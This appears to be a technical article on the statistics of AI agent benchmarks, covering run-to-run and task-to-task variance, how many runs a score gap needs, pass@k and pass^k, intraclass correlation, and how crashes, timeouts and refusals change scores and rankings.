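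Fifty-two runs give a good estimate of how an agent does on one task with one set of data, but not of how it will do on other tasks or data. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the finished programs on flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the original code, and the larger model's lead fell from 0.87 to 0.44 standard deviations.

### Luck in the runs and luck in the tasks

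A benchmark's tasks are also a draw. Its builders could have written or collected 500 others, and some agents would have done better on those. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, write the variance of a score as

Var(score) = (1/N) (σ_b² + μ_w / R)

where N is the number of tasks and R the number of runs. The term σ_b² is the variance of the success probabilities p_i between tasks, and μ_w is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), the variation between trials at the same task. More runs shrink only the part that contains μ_w. More tasks shrink both.

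If the claim is only that one agent is better on these particular tasks, the uncertainty comes only from random variation between runs, and the variance is μ_w/(NR). The broader claim that the agent is better at this kind of work must also account for variation between tasks. Wang argues that most benchmarks are meant to support the broader claim, and criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench for basing its confidence intervals only on variation between runs.

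Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, with five runs for each of two prompts. On average, a model solved a problem in all five runs or failed it in all five about 80% of the time. Because results varied so little between runs, even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most.

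They also found that a common shortcut, treating five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results, makes the interval about half as wide as it should be for claims about new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for claims about the same 99.

The models in that study wrote each solution in one response, without tools and at a low temperature. Repetition may help more with agents. For tasks with a pass or fail result, σ_b² + μ_w equals S(1 − S), where S is the success rate, so S and s are enough to separate the two terms. Using Bjarnason and colleagues' figures for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym (S = 34.4%, s = 1.5 points), about half of the variance of a single run comes from luck, and unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 29%. It would narrow the interval for Devstral-2 in nano-agent by 14%, the same as for the median model on LeetCode.

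Benchmark builders with a fixed budget have to choose between more tasks and more runs. If a new task costs c_p and a trial costs c_g, the variance is smallest at

R = √( μ_w c_p / (σ_b² c_g) )

With the LeetCode values, five runs per task is the best choice when a task costs about 88 times as much as a run. When tasks are cheap to make, the money is better spent on more tasks than on more runs. Estimating μ_w still requires at least two runs per task.

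### Comparing two agents task by task

Some tasks are hard for every agent. When two agents attempt the same tasks, much of this shared difficulty cancels out of the gap between their scores. Miller (2024) brought this kind of paired comparison to language model evaluation in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

With one run each, only the tasks on which the agents disagree provide any information about the gap. If b is the number of tasks that only agent A solves, and c the number that only agent B solves, then

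gap = (b − c) / N

standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)²/N ) / N

Suppose A solves 396 of 500 tasks (79.2%) and B solves 394 (78.8%). Then b − c is 2, but b and c cannot be calculated from the scores alone. The counts in this table are assumptions.

| Only A solves (assumed) | Only B solves (assumed) | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for A's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.28 | −0.2 to 1.0 |
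| 12 | 10 | 0.94 | −1.4 to 2.2 |
| 42 | 40 | 1.81 | −3.1 to 3.9 |
| 84 | 82 | 2.58 | −4.7 to 5.5 |

In the bottom row, the agents' successes are roughly unrelated, so the standard error is the same as in an unpaired comparison. The row with 42 and 40 is probably the most realistic. Wang compared many pairs of models and agents and found that the standard error of the gap is usually close to that of one agent's score, √(S(1 − S)/N), which is 1.8 points here.

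Every interval in the table includes zero, so one run of each model cannot establish a two-task lead. Jarmak recommends McNemar's test for paired results like these, which uses only b and c. With the exact version of the test, if B passes no task that A fails, A must pass at least six tasks that B fails to reach the usual 5% threshold.

Wang's rule also gives a quick check on whether a gap between published scores could be luck. Near 79% on SWE-bench Verified, two agents with one run each need to be about 3.6 points apart. Near 83% on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, they need to be about 8 points apart. With several runs, the evaluator averages each agent's results on each task and subtracts one agent's average from the other's. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

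Repeating runs can help a paired comparison more than it helps a single score. Wang finds that once the difficulty of the shared tasks cancels out, most of the remaining noise usually comes from variation between runs. In one example, two training methods applied to the same starting model produced slightly different results on SWE-bench Verified. The gap was 1.7 standard errors with one result per task, and 3.5 after averaging over five successive versions of each model. Models from different companies have far less in common than these two did, so the benefit for them will often be smaller. Zhou and colleagues also used paired comparisons, and after five runs they still could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in their ranking.

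Pairing works only if both agents receive the same task. Jarmak rejected one of her planned experiments because it altered the code repository for only one of the two systems, so tasks with the same name were no longer the same.

### How many runs a gap needs

The number of runs can be worked out before spending any money on them. Suppose two agents have the same standard deviation s between runs, and each makes n runs on a fixed set of tasks. The gap between their averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). By convention, a gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which limits false alarms to 5%. To have an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true gap d must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, since 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. This means that

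d = (1.96 + 0.84) s √(2/n)

and therefore

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² s² / d²

If the standard deviation s is 1.5 points and the gap is 2 points, n is 8.8, which rounds up to 9 runs for each agent. For a gap of 1 point, n is 35.3, which rounds up to 36 runs. Bjarnason and colleagues give the number of runs needed for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they observed.

| True gap | s = 0.7 | s = 1.5 | s = 1.8 |
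|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs. If the true gap between the agents at 79.2% and 78.8% were 0.4 points, each would need 221 runs at s = 1.5, or 221,000 trials in total. For most purposes, an evaluator should treat them as tied and choose on price or speed. Larger gaps take fewer runs to detect, and ten runs each were enough to establish the 3.1-point reversal in R2E-Gym at temperature 0.

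Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculate that detecting the benefit of the larger model on the flight-delay task would take about 21 runs per model. Separating the best harness from the worst would take 39 runs each on GLM-5.3 and 113 on GLM-5.3 Flash. They chose these pairs after seeing the results, which makes the gaps look too large and the numbers of runs too small.

The formula assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. Eleven of Bjarnason and colleagues' twelve configurations passed a test for this, though ten runs are too few for the test to detect modest departures. The formula also accounts only for variation between runs, so thirty-six runs can show which agent is better on these 500 tasks, but not which is better on other tasks. Comparing the many pairs on a leaderboard requires a stricter threshold than 1.96.

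With too few runs, even the order of two agents is unreliable. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of s√2, or 2.1 points at s = 1.5. If the true gap is 1 point, the worse agent scores higher whenever luck shifts the difference by more than 1 point (0.47 standard deviations) in its favour, which happens about 32% of the time. The same calculation for GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash gives 27%, close to the 28% that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka observed in their runs.

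| Runs per agent | Worse agent ahead, true gap 1 point | Worse agent ahead, true gap 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 17% |
| 3 | 21% | 5% |
| 5 | 15% | 2% |
| 9 | 8% | 0.2% |

Choosing the better agent takes fewer runs than proving that it is better. With nine runs each and a true gap of 1 point, the better agent leads 92% of the time, but its lead is statistically significant only about 29% of the time. Someone choosing between two similarly priced agents can reasonably pick the leader, but would need more runs to publish a claim that it is better.

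### Which orders survive repetition

When the differences between agents are large compared with s, repeating the benchmark changes little of the ranking. Liu and colleagues ran eight agents three times on the 32 tasks of the first version of Accelerate Bench. An agent's score is the share of the original running time it saves, and average scores ranged from 11.8% to 35.8%. The standard deviation between rounds was 0.6 to 3.9 points. Kendall's tau between any two rounds was 0.79 to 0.86, so two or three of the 28 pairs changed order. Hy4-Preview came first, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash second and Hy3 last in every round. The only swaps were between third and fourth place, and among fifth, sixth and seventh, where the averages were within three points of each other.

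*CRM-Agent-Bench* gives a similar result for business software. Sixteen agents attempted its 555 tasks in three rounds, and Spearman's rho between pairs of rounds was 0.922, 0.869 and 0.934. The three weakest agents were always about ten points or more behind most of the others, which helps keep these correlations high. Agents with closer scores did change places. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of GPT-5.6 Terra in the second round and behind it in the third.

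Gemini 3.8 Flash led in all three rounds, with Claude Opus 5 second (once tied with GPT-5.5). Gemini's lead was only five tasks, or 0.9 points, in the first round, but it averaged 2.2 points over the three. Two equally good agents would finish in the same order in all three rounds a quarter of the time, so the unbroken lead is weak evidence by itself. The average lead is about twice its standard error, which makes a real difference likely but not certain. The same score can also come from solving different tasks. Gemini solved 480 tasks in each of the second and third rounds, but in each it solved 15 tasks that it failed in the other. Measures such as pass^k capture this inconsistency.

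Rankings can be stable across repeated runs even on long tasks, where early luck has more time to build up. *Business Arena* (2026) had 15 models each run a simulated business ten times, then repeatedly split each model's runs into two random halves and ranked the models on each half. The two rankings had an average rho of 0.898, and the same three models led in 98.7% of the splits. All the runs used the same simulated market, however, so the result does not show whether the order would hold in another one.

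In a large field, the middle of the ranking is much less stable than the top. *The Agentic Observer Hackathon* (2026) ranked 102 teams whose systems made decisions in simulated astronomical surveys, with three runs on each of four tasks. When the runs were resampled, the 90% intervals for the top ten teams covered at most two places, while the typical interval for teams ranked 31st to 60th covered 20. Only 18 of the 101 pairs of adjacent teams were clearly separated, and the organisers recommend reading the middle of the table as groups of similar performance.

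## Average success and consistent success

Repeated runs show how precise an estimate of an agent's success rate is. They also show how the successes are spread across tasks, which can differ a lot between agents with similar success rates.

Suppose agent A always solves the same 60% of a benchmark's tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B has a 65% chance of solving each task. B's success rate, or pass@1, is five percentage points higher. If each agent tries every task four times, pass@4 is the chance that at least one attempt at a task succeeds, and pass^4 ("pass hat 4") is the chance that all four do. The table gives both measures for each agent.

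| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Calculation for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 65% | 0.65 |
| pass@4 | 60% | 98.5% | 1 − 0.35⁴ |
| pass^4 | 60% | 17.9% | 0.65⁴ |

B's lead grows to 38.5 points if one success is enough. If every attempt must succeed, A leads by 42.1 points.

### Which work calls for which measure

*τ-bench* (2024), a customer-service benchmark, introduced pass^k as a counterpart to pass@k, which programmers already used for code generation. Code often comes with tests that identify a working solution. A team with good tests could run agent B four times on each bug and nearly always get a fix. Extra attempts are of little use without a way to recognise the right answer.

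pass^k suits work where the same request keeps coming back and nobody checks each result. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two, under the same policy. Customers in identical circumstances would get different answers, which could expose the airline to legal claims.

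For a stream of different tasks that each come up once, the plain success rate gives the expected number of successes. B completes 65 of 100 such tasks and A completes 60. A may still be the better choice, because it always fails on the same kinds of task. Once a company has identified them, it can give those tasks to people and let A do the rest unchecked. B can fail on any kind of task, so someone has to check all its work.

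### Estimating both from repeated trials

If an agent succeeds in c of m trials at a task, the standard estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the m trials, and k is at most m. The evaluator then averages over tasks. The formulas count groups of trials. With three successes in five trials, there are ten possible pairs, of which three contain two successes and one contains two failures. pass^2 is therefore 0.3 and pass@2 is 0.9.

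Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average, because it can count the same successful trial more than once. For a task that an agent solves half the time, this method gives an average pass^4 estimate of 14.4% from five trials, while the true value is 6.3%.

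*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces the business-workflow benchmark Thinkingbox, uses the shortcut anyway, because the standard estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes. Those zeros are a problem when judging a single task, but across hundreds of tasks they offset the overestimates from tasks where the agent was lucky. The standard estimate is therefore better for a benchmark score.

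Milletarì and Kundu also give the variance of the standard pass^k estimate for a task with success probability p:

Var = Σ h(r) (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k))

The sum runs over r from 1 to k, and h(r) is the chance that two randomly chosen groups of k trials have exactly r trials in common. For agent B with five trials on each of 100 tasks, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points for pass^4 and 2.1 percentage points for the success rate. Since B's pass^4 is only 17.9%, its estimate is much less precise relative to its size than the estimate of the success rate.

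When k equals m, pass^k is the share of tasks that the agent solved in every trial. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies McNemar's test to this measure to study how reliability on the same tasks changes between settings. Comparisons between settings or between agents need the same number of trials on both sides, because each extra trial is another chance to fail.

Both estimates assume that each trial starts fresh. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. Benchmarks can reset a database between trials, but a live booking system keeps any changes a failed attempt made. pass@k can therefore overstate what retrying achieves in practice.

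### How large a lead consistency can overturn

For two attempts, the effect of inconsistency has a simple form. With S as the success rate and μ_w again as the average of p(1 − p) over tasks,

pass@2 = S + μ_w

pass^2 = S − μ_w

An agent with the lower success rate therefore leads on pass^2 if its μ_w is smaller by more than the gap in success rates. A's μ_w is zero and B's is 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.23, so A leads on pass^2 even though B's success rate is 0.05 higher. Because μ_w cannot exceed 0.25, a lead in success rate of more than 0.25 cannot reverse at k = 2.

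Rankings by average success and by pass^k can differ more as the number of attempts, k, grows. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that pass^k is at least S^k, its value when every task has the same chance of success, and at most S, its value when an agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others. An agent with a success rate of 80% can therefore have a pass^4 anywhere from 41% to 80%.

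A lead can also disappear on pass@k. Milletarì and Kundu compared Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training by reinforcement learning, with 20 trials on each of Thinkingbox's 507 tasks. The success rate rose in all five business settings, by 3.9 to 14.5 points. But the difference was no longer statistically significant at pass@5, and at pass@20 the two models were almost level. The gains in pass^k were more noticeable. Training had mainly made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

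### Unstable tasks behind a steady score

In five runs of GLM-5.1 on *AgentLens*, results varied much more between runs on some tasks than on others. The 32 test cases pair each of 16 coding tasks with two simulated users, one neutral and one irritable.

| Successes in five runs | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 15 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

GLM-5.1 had an average success rate of 72.5% over five runs. It solved 96.9% of the cases at least once, but only 46.9% (15 cases) in all five runs, a measure called pass^5. If every case had had a 72.5% chance of success in each run, pass^5 would have been about 20%. The actual figure is higher because the model solved some cases much more reliably than others. The benchmark's overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 between runs on a scale of 100, even though half the cases had mixed results.

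Long tasks can produce much larger swings in scores. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work across 23 web applications, resetting the applications before each trial. In one task, the agent had to approve an expense claim in one program, record and pay the bill in a second, and log the work in a third. Each score below is the weighted share of checks that the result passed.

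| Run | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

On one task, Qwen led Gemini by 0.70 in the first run and trailed it by 0.60 in the third. On another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.214 and 0.679 in three runs. Shi and colleagues suggest that early choices, such as which program to open first, can commit an agent to a path that uses up its remaining steps. They picked these cases as illustrations, so typical swings are probably smaller. Across the benchmark, taking the best of three runs raised the average score of four models by about 8 points.

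None of these trials counts as a success, since a success requires every check to pass. The best models on SaaS-Bench fully complete only 3.8% of tasks, so pass^k would be close to zero for all of them and could hardly rank them. Partial scores give more information about consistency on tasks this hard.

### Splitting the variance with the intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) expresses consistency as a share of the total variance:

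ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + μ_w)

Here σ_b² is the variance of success probabilities between tasks. The ICC is 1 for agent A, whose results depend entirely on the task, and 0 for agent B, whose results depend entirely on luck.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues ran 64 trials per question on two benchmarks. GAIA has questions for a general assistant at three levels of difficulty, and FRAMES questions require facts from several documents. On GAIA, they tested two models with web search.

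| GAIA level | GPT-4o success rate | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 success rate | GPT-5 ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| 2 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| 3 (hardest) | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |

GPT-5 has the higher ICC at every level, which Mustahsan and colleagues take as a sign that it is more reliable as well as more capable. But the ICC also depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty for that agent. On level 3, GPT-4o fails almost every task, so its results vary little between tasks or between trials. Its μ_w is about 0.04 and GPT-5's is about 0.09, so GPT-5's results vary more from trial to trial in absolute terms.

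On a sample of 50 FRAMES questions, the most accurate agent had the lowest ICC. The last column is calculated from the other two, using pass^2 = S − (1 − ICC) × S(1 − S).

| Agent | Success rate | ICC | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search | 77.3% | 0.496 | 68% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 0.655 | 61% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 66.4% | 0.689 | 60% |
| GPT-4o with search | 63.5% | 0.735 | 57% |
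| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 0.713 | 56% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.8% | 0.663 | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 0.712 | 31% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.2% | 0.617 | 26% |

Despite its low ICC, GPT-5 is still the most likely to answer the same question correctly twice, and all eight agents keep their order on pass^2. A buyer who needs repeated success should therefore compare pass^k rather than treat a higher ICC as better. Mustahsan and colleagues suggest using the ICC as a tiebreaker between agents of similar accuracy, which makes more sense. Some of the inconsistency may also come from crashes and timeouts, which they counted as wrong answers.

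They report that the ICC settles after 8 to 16 trials per question on GAIA's easier levels and after about 32 on level 3. With few trials, their estimates are too high. GPT-4o's ICC on level 3 was 0.428 with two trials and 0.304 with 64. Most of this drop comes from their formula, which uses the variance of the observed task averages as σ_b². Chance variation in those averages adds μ_w/m to the variance. An evaluator who subtracts this amount should need fewer trials for a stable estimate.

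### Whether reliability carries over to other tasks

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, measure more than repeated success. They borrow four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and define twelve metrics for them:

- consistency, or whether an agent gets the same results, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task
- robustness to failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions
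- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, which covers how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm follows

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench tasks, excluding 24 τ-bench tasks with known errors. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. Further runs used five rewordings of each instruction, altered data formats, or tools that failed with a probability of 20%. The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions and leaves out safety, because an average could obscure a rare but severe failure.

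The metric for repeated outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the observed success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that an earlier version gave every task with mixed results a zero, so older figures are not comparable. Even the corrected metric overstates consistency when there are few runs. If an agent has a true 50% chance of success on a task, the task scores 0.2 on average over five runs instead of 0.

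Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In the tracker, the same agent's scores on the separate dimensions also differ substantially between the two benchmarks, so an agent that is dependable on open-ended questions may not be in customer service. However, the benchmarks used different harnesses, so the type of task may not be the only cause.

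Mustahsan and colleagues' figures suggest that rankings by consistency alone also change with the benchmark. Seven of their agents ran on 50 questions from each of GAIA and FRAMES. The agents' rankings on the two benchmarks have a Spearman correlation of 0.86 by success rate, but −0.07 by consistency (ICC). The ICCs on GAIA are so close together that chance could explain much of the disagreement between the consistency rankings. Consistency can also vary within a benchmark. On *DMAIC-Bench*, GLM-5.3-Flash is more consistent on tasks where the right decision is to go ahead than on those where it should stop, and Claude Sonnet 5 shows the reverse.

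### How far consistency follows from accuracy

An agent that solved every task would also be perfectly consistent, so it would need no separate measure of consistency. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. The largest possible gap between average success and pass^k shrinks quickly as the success rate approaches 100%. At a success rate of 95%, pass^4 must lie between 81% and 95%, and at 99% it must lie between 96% and 99%.

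Their own results partly support the objection. Success rate and overall reliability have a Spearman correlation of 0.88 across the 15 agents in the tracker. Part of this agreement is built in, because the predictability score penalises confident failures and a confident agent can therefore improve it by failing less. Predictability also varies more between agents than consistency or robustness does. Outcome consistency alone has a correlation of 0.57 with success rate. The agent with the lowest success rate, 16.7%, has a fairly high consistency of 0.80 because it fails so regularly.

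pass^k gives no credit for regular failure, which makes it a fairer test of the objection. With five runs, a consistency score C corresponds to a μ_w of about (1 − C)/4 × 5/4, and subtracting that from the success rate gives pass^2. On the tracker's rounded figures, only three of the 105 pairs of agents change order between pass@1 and pass^2. In all three, the success rates are less than 4 points apart. The clearest case is an agent with a success rate of 50.3% and a consistency of 0.55, which falls behind one with 49.9% and 0.67. Their pass^2 values are about 36% and 40%, a gap small enough to be luck. For most pairs, then, the more accurate agent is also the more likely to succeed twice, and consistency matters mainly when success rates are close or a job needs many successes in a row.

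## Counting crashes, timeouts and refusals

Success rate, pass^k and the other measures described so far treat every trial as a success or a failure. An evaluator can count a trial that doesn't finish as a failure, leave it out or run it again, and this choice can change which of two agents ranks higher.

### What stopped the trial

The agent, the provider or the test bed may cause a crash, timeout or refusal. The agent may write unreadable tool calls, exceed the limit on output tokens or use up its container's memory. The provider (the company that serves the model) may have an outage, respond slowly or block a request on safety grounds. The test bed (the machines and software that run the benchmark) may kill a container that was working properly or fail to set one up.

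An agent's score should include crashes that would also happen in real use, but not those caused by a broken test machine. However, an error message often has more than one possible explanation.

| How the trial ends | Possible fault of the agent | Possible fault elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Container runs out of memory | It installed large packages it did not need | The limit left no room for a brief spike |
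| Timeout | It kept trying an approach that was not working | The provider responded slowly |
| Unreadable tool call | The model ignored the required format | The parser was too strict |
| Output limit reached | The model wrote far more than it needed to | The evaluator left a higher limit switched off |
| Refusal | The model declined a legitimate task | The test set-up blocked the usual fallback model |

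Unreadable tool calls depend on the harness as well as the agent. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) moved seven agent benchmarks into one shared harness. On a set of database tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 36.7% in the original harness, which read the model's actions from plain text, and 63.3% in the new one, which uses structured tool calls. Based on the logs, most of the gain probably came from fewer parsing failures.

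Zhu and colleagues also had a language model label every failed trial with one or more of six categories. Three concern the agent's decisions: output that the harness cannot parse, calls to tools that don't exist or with invalid parameters, and faulty reasoning. The other three are running out of steps, context or time. Parsing failures made up 37.8% of DeepSeek-V3.2's labels, and faulty reasoning made up 31.8%. Faulty reasoning made up 71.6% of Qwen3-235B's labels, and running out of steps made up 32.4% of GPT-5-mini's labels. No category covers faults of the provider or the test bed, so a timeout caused by a slow server gets the same label as one caused by a slow agent.

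### Three ways to count the same trials

Suppose model A succeeds in 80% of the trials it finishes and crashes in 15% of all its trials. Model B succeeds in 72% of the trials it finishes and crashes in 3% of all its trials.

| Counting rule | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score crashes as failures | 0.85 × 80% = 68.0% | 0.97 × 72% = 69.8% | B, by 1.8 points |
| Exclude crashed trials | 80% | 72% | A, by 8 points |
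| Rerun crashed trials until they finish | about 80% | about 72% | A, by about 8 points |

The last row assumes that each model's crashes are spread evenly over the tasks and that the model succeeds at the same rate in reruns as in its other finished trials.

Each rule contains an assumption about how the crashed trials would have ended without the crash. With c and q again as the crash rate and the success rate of finished trials, let r be the share of crashed trials that would have succeeded. The success rate without crashes is then

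S = (1 − c) q + c r

Scoring crashes as failures sets r to 0, and excluding them sets r equal to q. If nothing is known about the crashed trials, r could be anything from 0 to 1, so S lies between (1 − c)q and (1 − c)q + c. The width of this range is the crash rate, c. The range runs from 68.0% to 83.0% for A and from 69.8% to 72.8% for B, so A could be ahead by as much as 13.2 points or behind by as much as 4.8.

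If more than about 32% of A's crashed trials would have succeeded, A is ahead regardless of how B's would have turned out, and if fewer than about 12% would have, B is ahead. An evaluator may therefore be able to tell which model leads by rerunning a sample of the crashed trials or reading their logs, without resolving every case. These ranges reflect only the uncertainty from missing outcomes, and sampling error adds to it.

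Scoring crashes as failures can be the right rule even when r is high. A company that will run the model in the same harness, with the same provider and limits, will get the same crashes. It needs to know how often the work gets done, which is 68.0% for A. S matters more to someone who expects to fix the cause of the crashes or wants to compare the models themselves.

Excluding crashed trials can also inflate the success rate when crashes fall mainly on hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and A crashes only on the hard ones. It succeeds in 94% of trials on easy tasks. On hard tasks it crashes in 30% of trials and succeeds in 60% of the rest. Its success rate over all finished trials is still 80%, but easy tasks make up 59% of those trials and only 50% of all trials, which raises the average. If the crashed trials would have succeeded as often as the other trials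 on hard tasks, the correct figure is (94 + 60)/2, or 77%.

Averaging within each task before averaging over tasks removes this distortion if every task has at least one finished trial. Rerunning until every trial finishes has the same effect. Neither method helps if the attempts that crash within a task are the ones that were going badly. An agent that runs out of memory only when it has chosen a hopeless approach will look better than it is, because each rerun gives it another chance to choose a good one.

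### What happened when Anthropic raised the limits

The experiment in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* gives some idea of how such trials would have ended. Anthropic's engineers noticed that their Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

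The cause was how Anthropic's system enforced resource limits. Container software has one setting for the resources it reserves for a container and another for the level at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the amount specified for each task, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a trial. The leaderboard's container provider allowed containers to exceed that amount temporarily.

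The engineers then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell each time they loosened the limits.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| As specified, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times as much | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
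| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the specified amount removed almost two thirds of the errors but made no clear difference to the success rate. According to Anthropic, most of the trials that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway, because the agent hit the limit while exploring and was not on the way to a correct solution. In the formula, r was therefore close to 0. Excluding those trials would have removed mostly failures and made the score too high.

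The flat success rate is only moderate evidence for this explanation by itself. If the rescued trials had succeeded 60% of the time, the success rate would have risen by about 2.2 points, which is not much more than the sampling error of one or two points that Anthropic mentions. But the engineers also saw the pattern in the data from the crashed trials, which makes the explanation more convincing.

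Above three times the specified resources, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every trial that no longer hit an error had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest must have come from trials that would previously have run to the end and failed. The extra resources made the benchmark easier as well as more stable, because the agent could now install large packages, start expensive subprocesses and run test suites that need a lot of memory.

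Resource limits could also change the order of two models. In the task bn-fit-modify, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some language models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory during the installation. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which needs far less memory, so tight limits favour the models that happen to start that way.

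The experiment does not measure how much this affects rankings. The effect went in the same direction for other Anthropic models, but its size varied. Anthropic has not rigorously tested models from other companies. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Allowing five times the memory raised the score there by 1.54 points, over 227 problems with ten attempts each.

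Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the resources reserved for a container and a higher limit at which it is killed. The two should be far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores at either level agree within the noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the specified amount meets both conditions. With such a limit, it is reasonable to count a trial that runs out of memory as the agent's failure, as Liu and colleagues do on Accelerate Bench. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until evaluators document and match their resource settings.

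### Error rates from 0 to 55.6%

Crash rates can differ enormously between models. If all models crashed equally often and for similar reasons, the counting rule would change their scores but rarely their order. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) tested nine small models that can run on a single local machine, using tasks that involved simulated devices such as door sensors and warehouse robots. Each model made 972 attempts. An attempt counted as an error if it stopped because of unparseable output, an invalid tool call, a breach of the tool's required format or a failure while the program was running.

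The last column of the table is calculated on the assumption that no attempt that ended in an error counted as completed.

| Model | Tasks completed | Attempts ending in an error | Completed, errors excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (14.8B) | 76% | 5.5% | 80% |
| Llama 3.2 (3.2B) | 58% | 0.0% | 58% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12.2B) | 49% | 1.9% | 50% |
| Ministral 3 (13.9B) | 42% | 10.5% | 47% |
| Granite 4 (3.4B) | 40% | 0.2% | 40% |
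| Hermes 3 (8.0B) | 39% | 0.0% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS (20.9B) | 34% | 55.6% | 77% |
| xLAM-2 (8.0B) | 25% | 52.8% | 53% |
| FunctionGemma (268M) | 19% | 0.5% | 19% |

Excluding errors would move GPT-OSS from seventh place to second and xLAM-2 from eighth to fourth. This would mislead anyone who plans to use them in the same set-up, because most of GPT-OSS's errors were malformed tool calls and breaches of the required format. Without the errors, GPT-OSS might be nearly as good as Qwen3, but the attempts it finished may have been the easier ones.

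xLAM-2 is a more disputable case. To save memory, Paschalides and colleagues ran it in a compressed version that stores each of the model's weights in only 3 bits, and they think this may have made its output less reliable. If so, some of its failures are due to a choice made by the evaluators. The design of the tools mattered too. Across all models, 11.4% of attempts ended in an error when the same functions were grouped into four tools, and 15.8% when they were combined into one.

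Some attempts also ended early without an error. With the single combined tool, models gave a final answer without calling any tool in 28.2% of attempts. A benchmark that checks only for error messages would count these as finished trials.

### Models that run out of time for different reasons

Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, gave ten models an hour to repair broken applications running on a live cluster of containers. The benchmark has 20 tasks, and each model attempted every task three times at each of its reasoning settings, for 3,000 trials in total. The clock started when the cluster was ready, so a slow set-up did not use up the agent's time. Before testing began, Fu and colleagues decided to rerun only trials in which the infrastructure or the harness failed, so timeouts stayed in the results.

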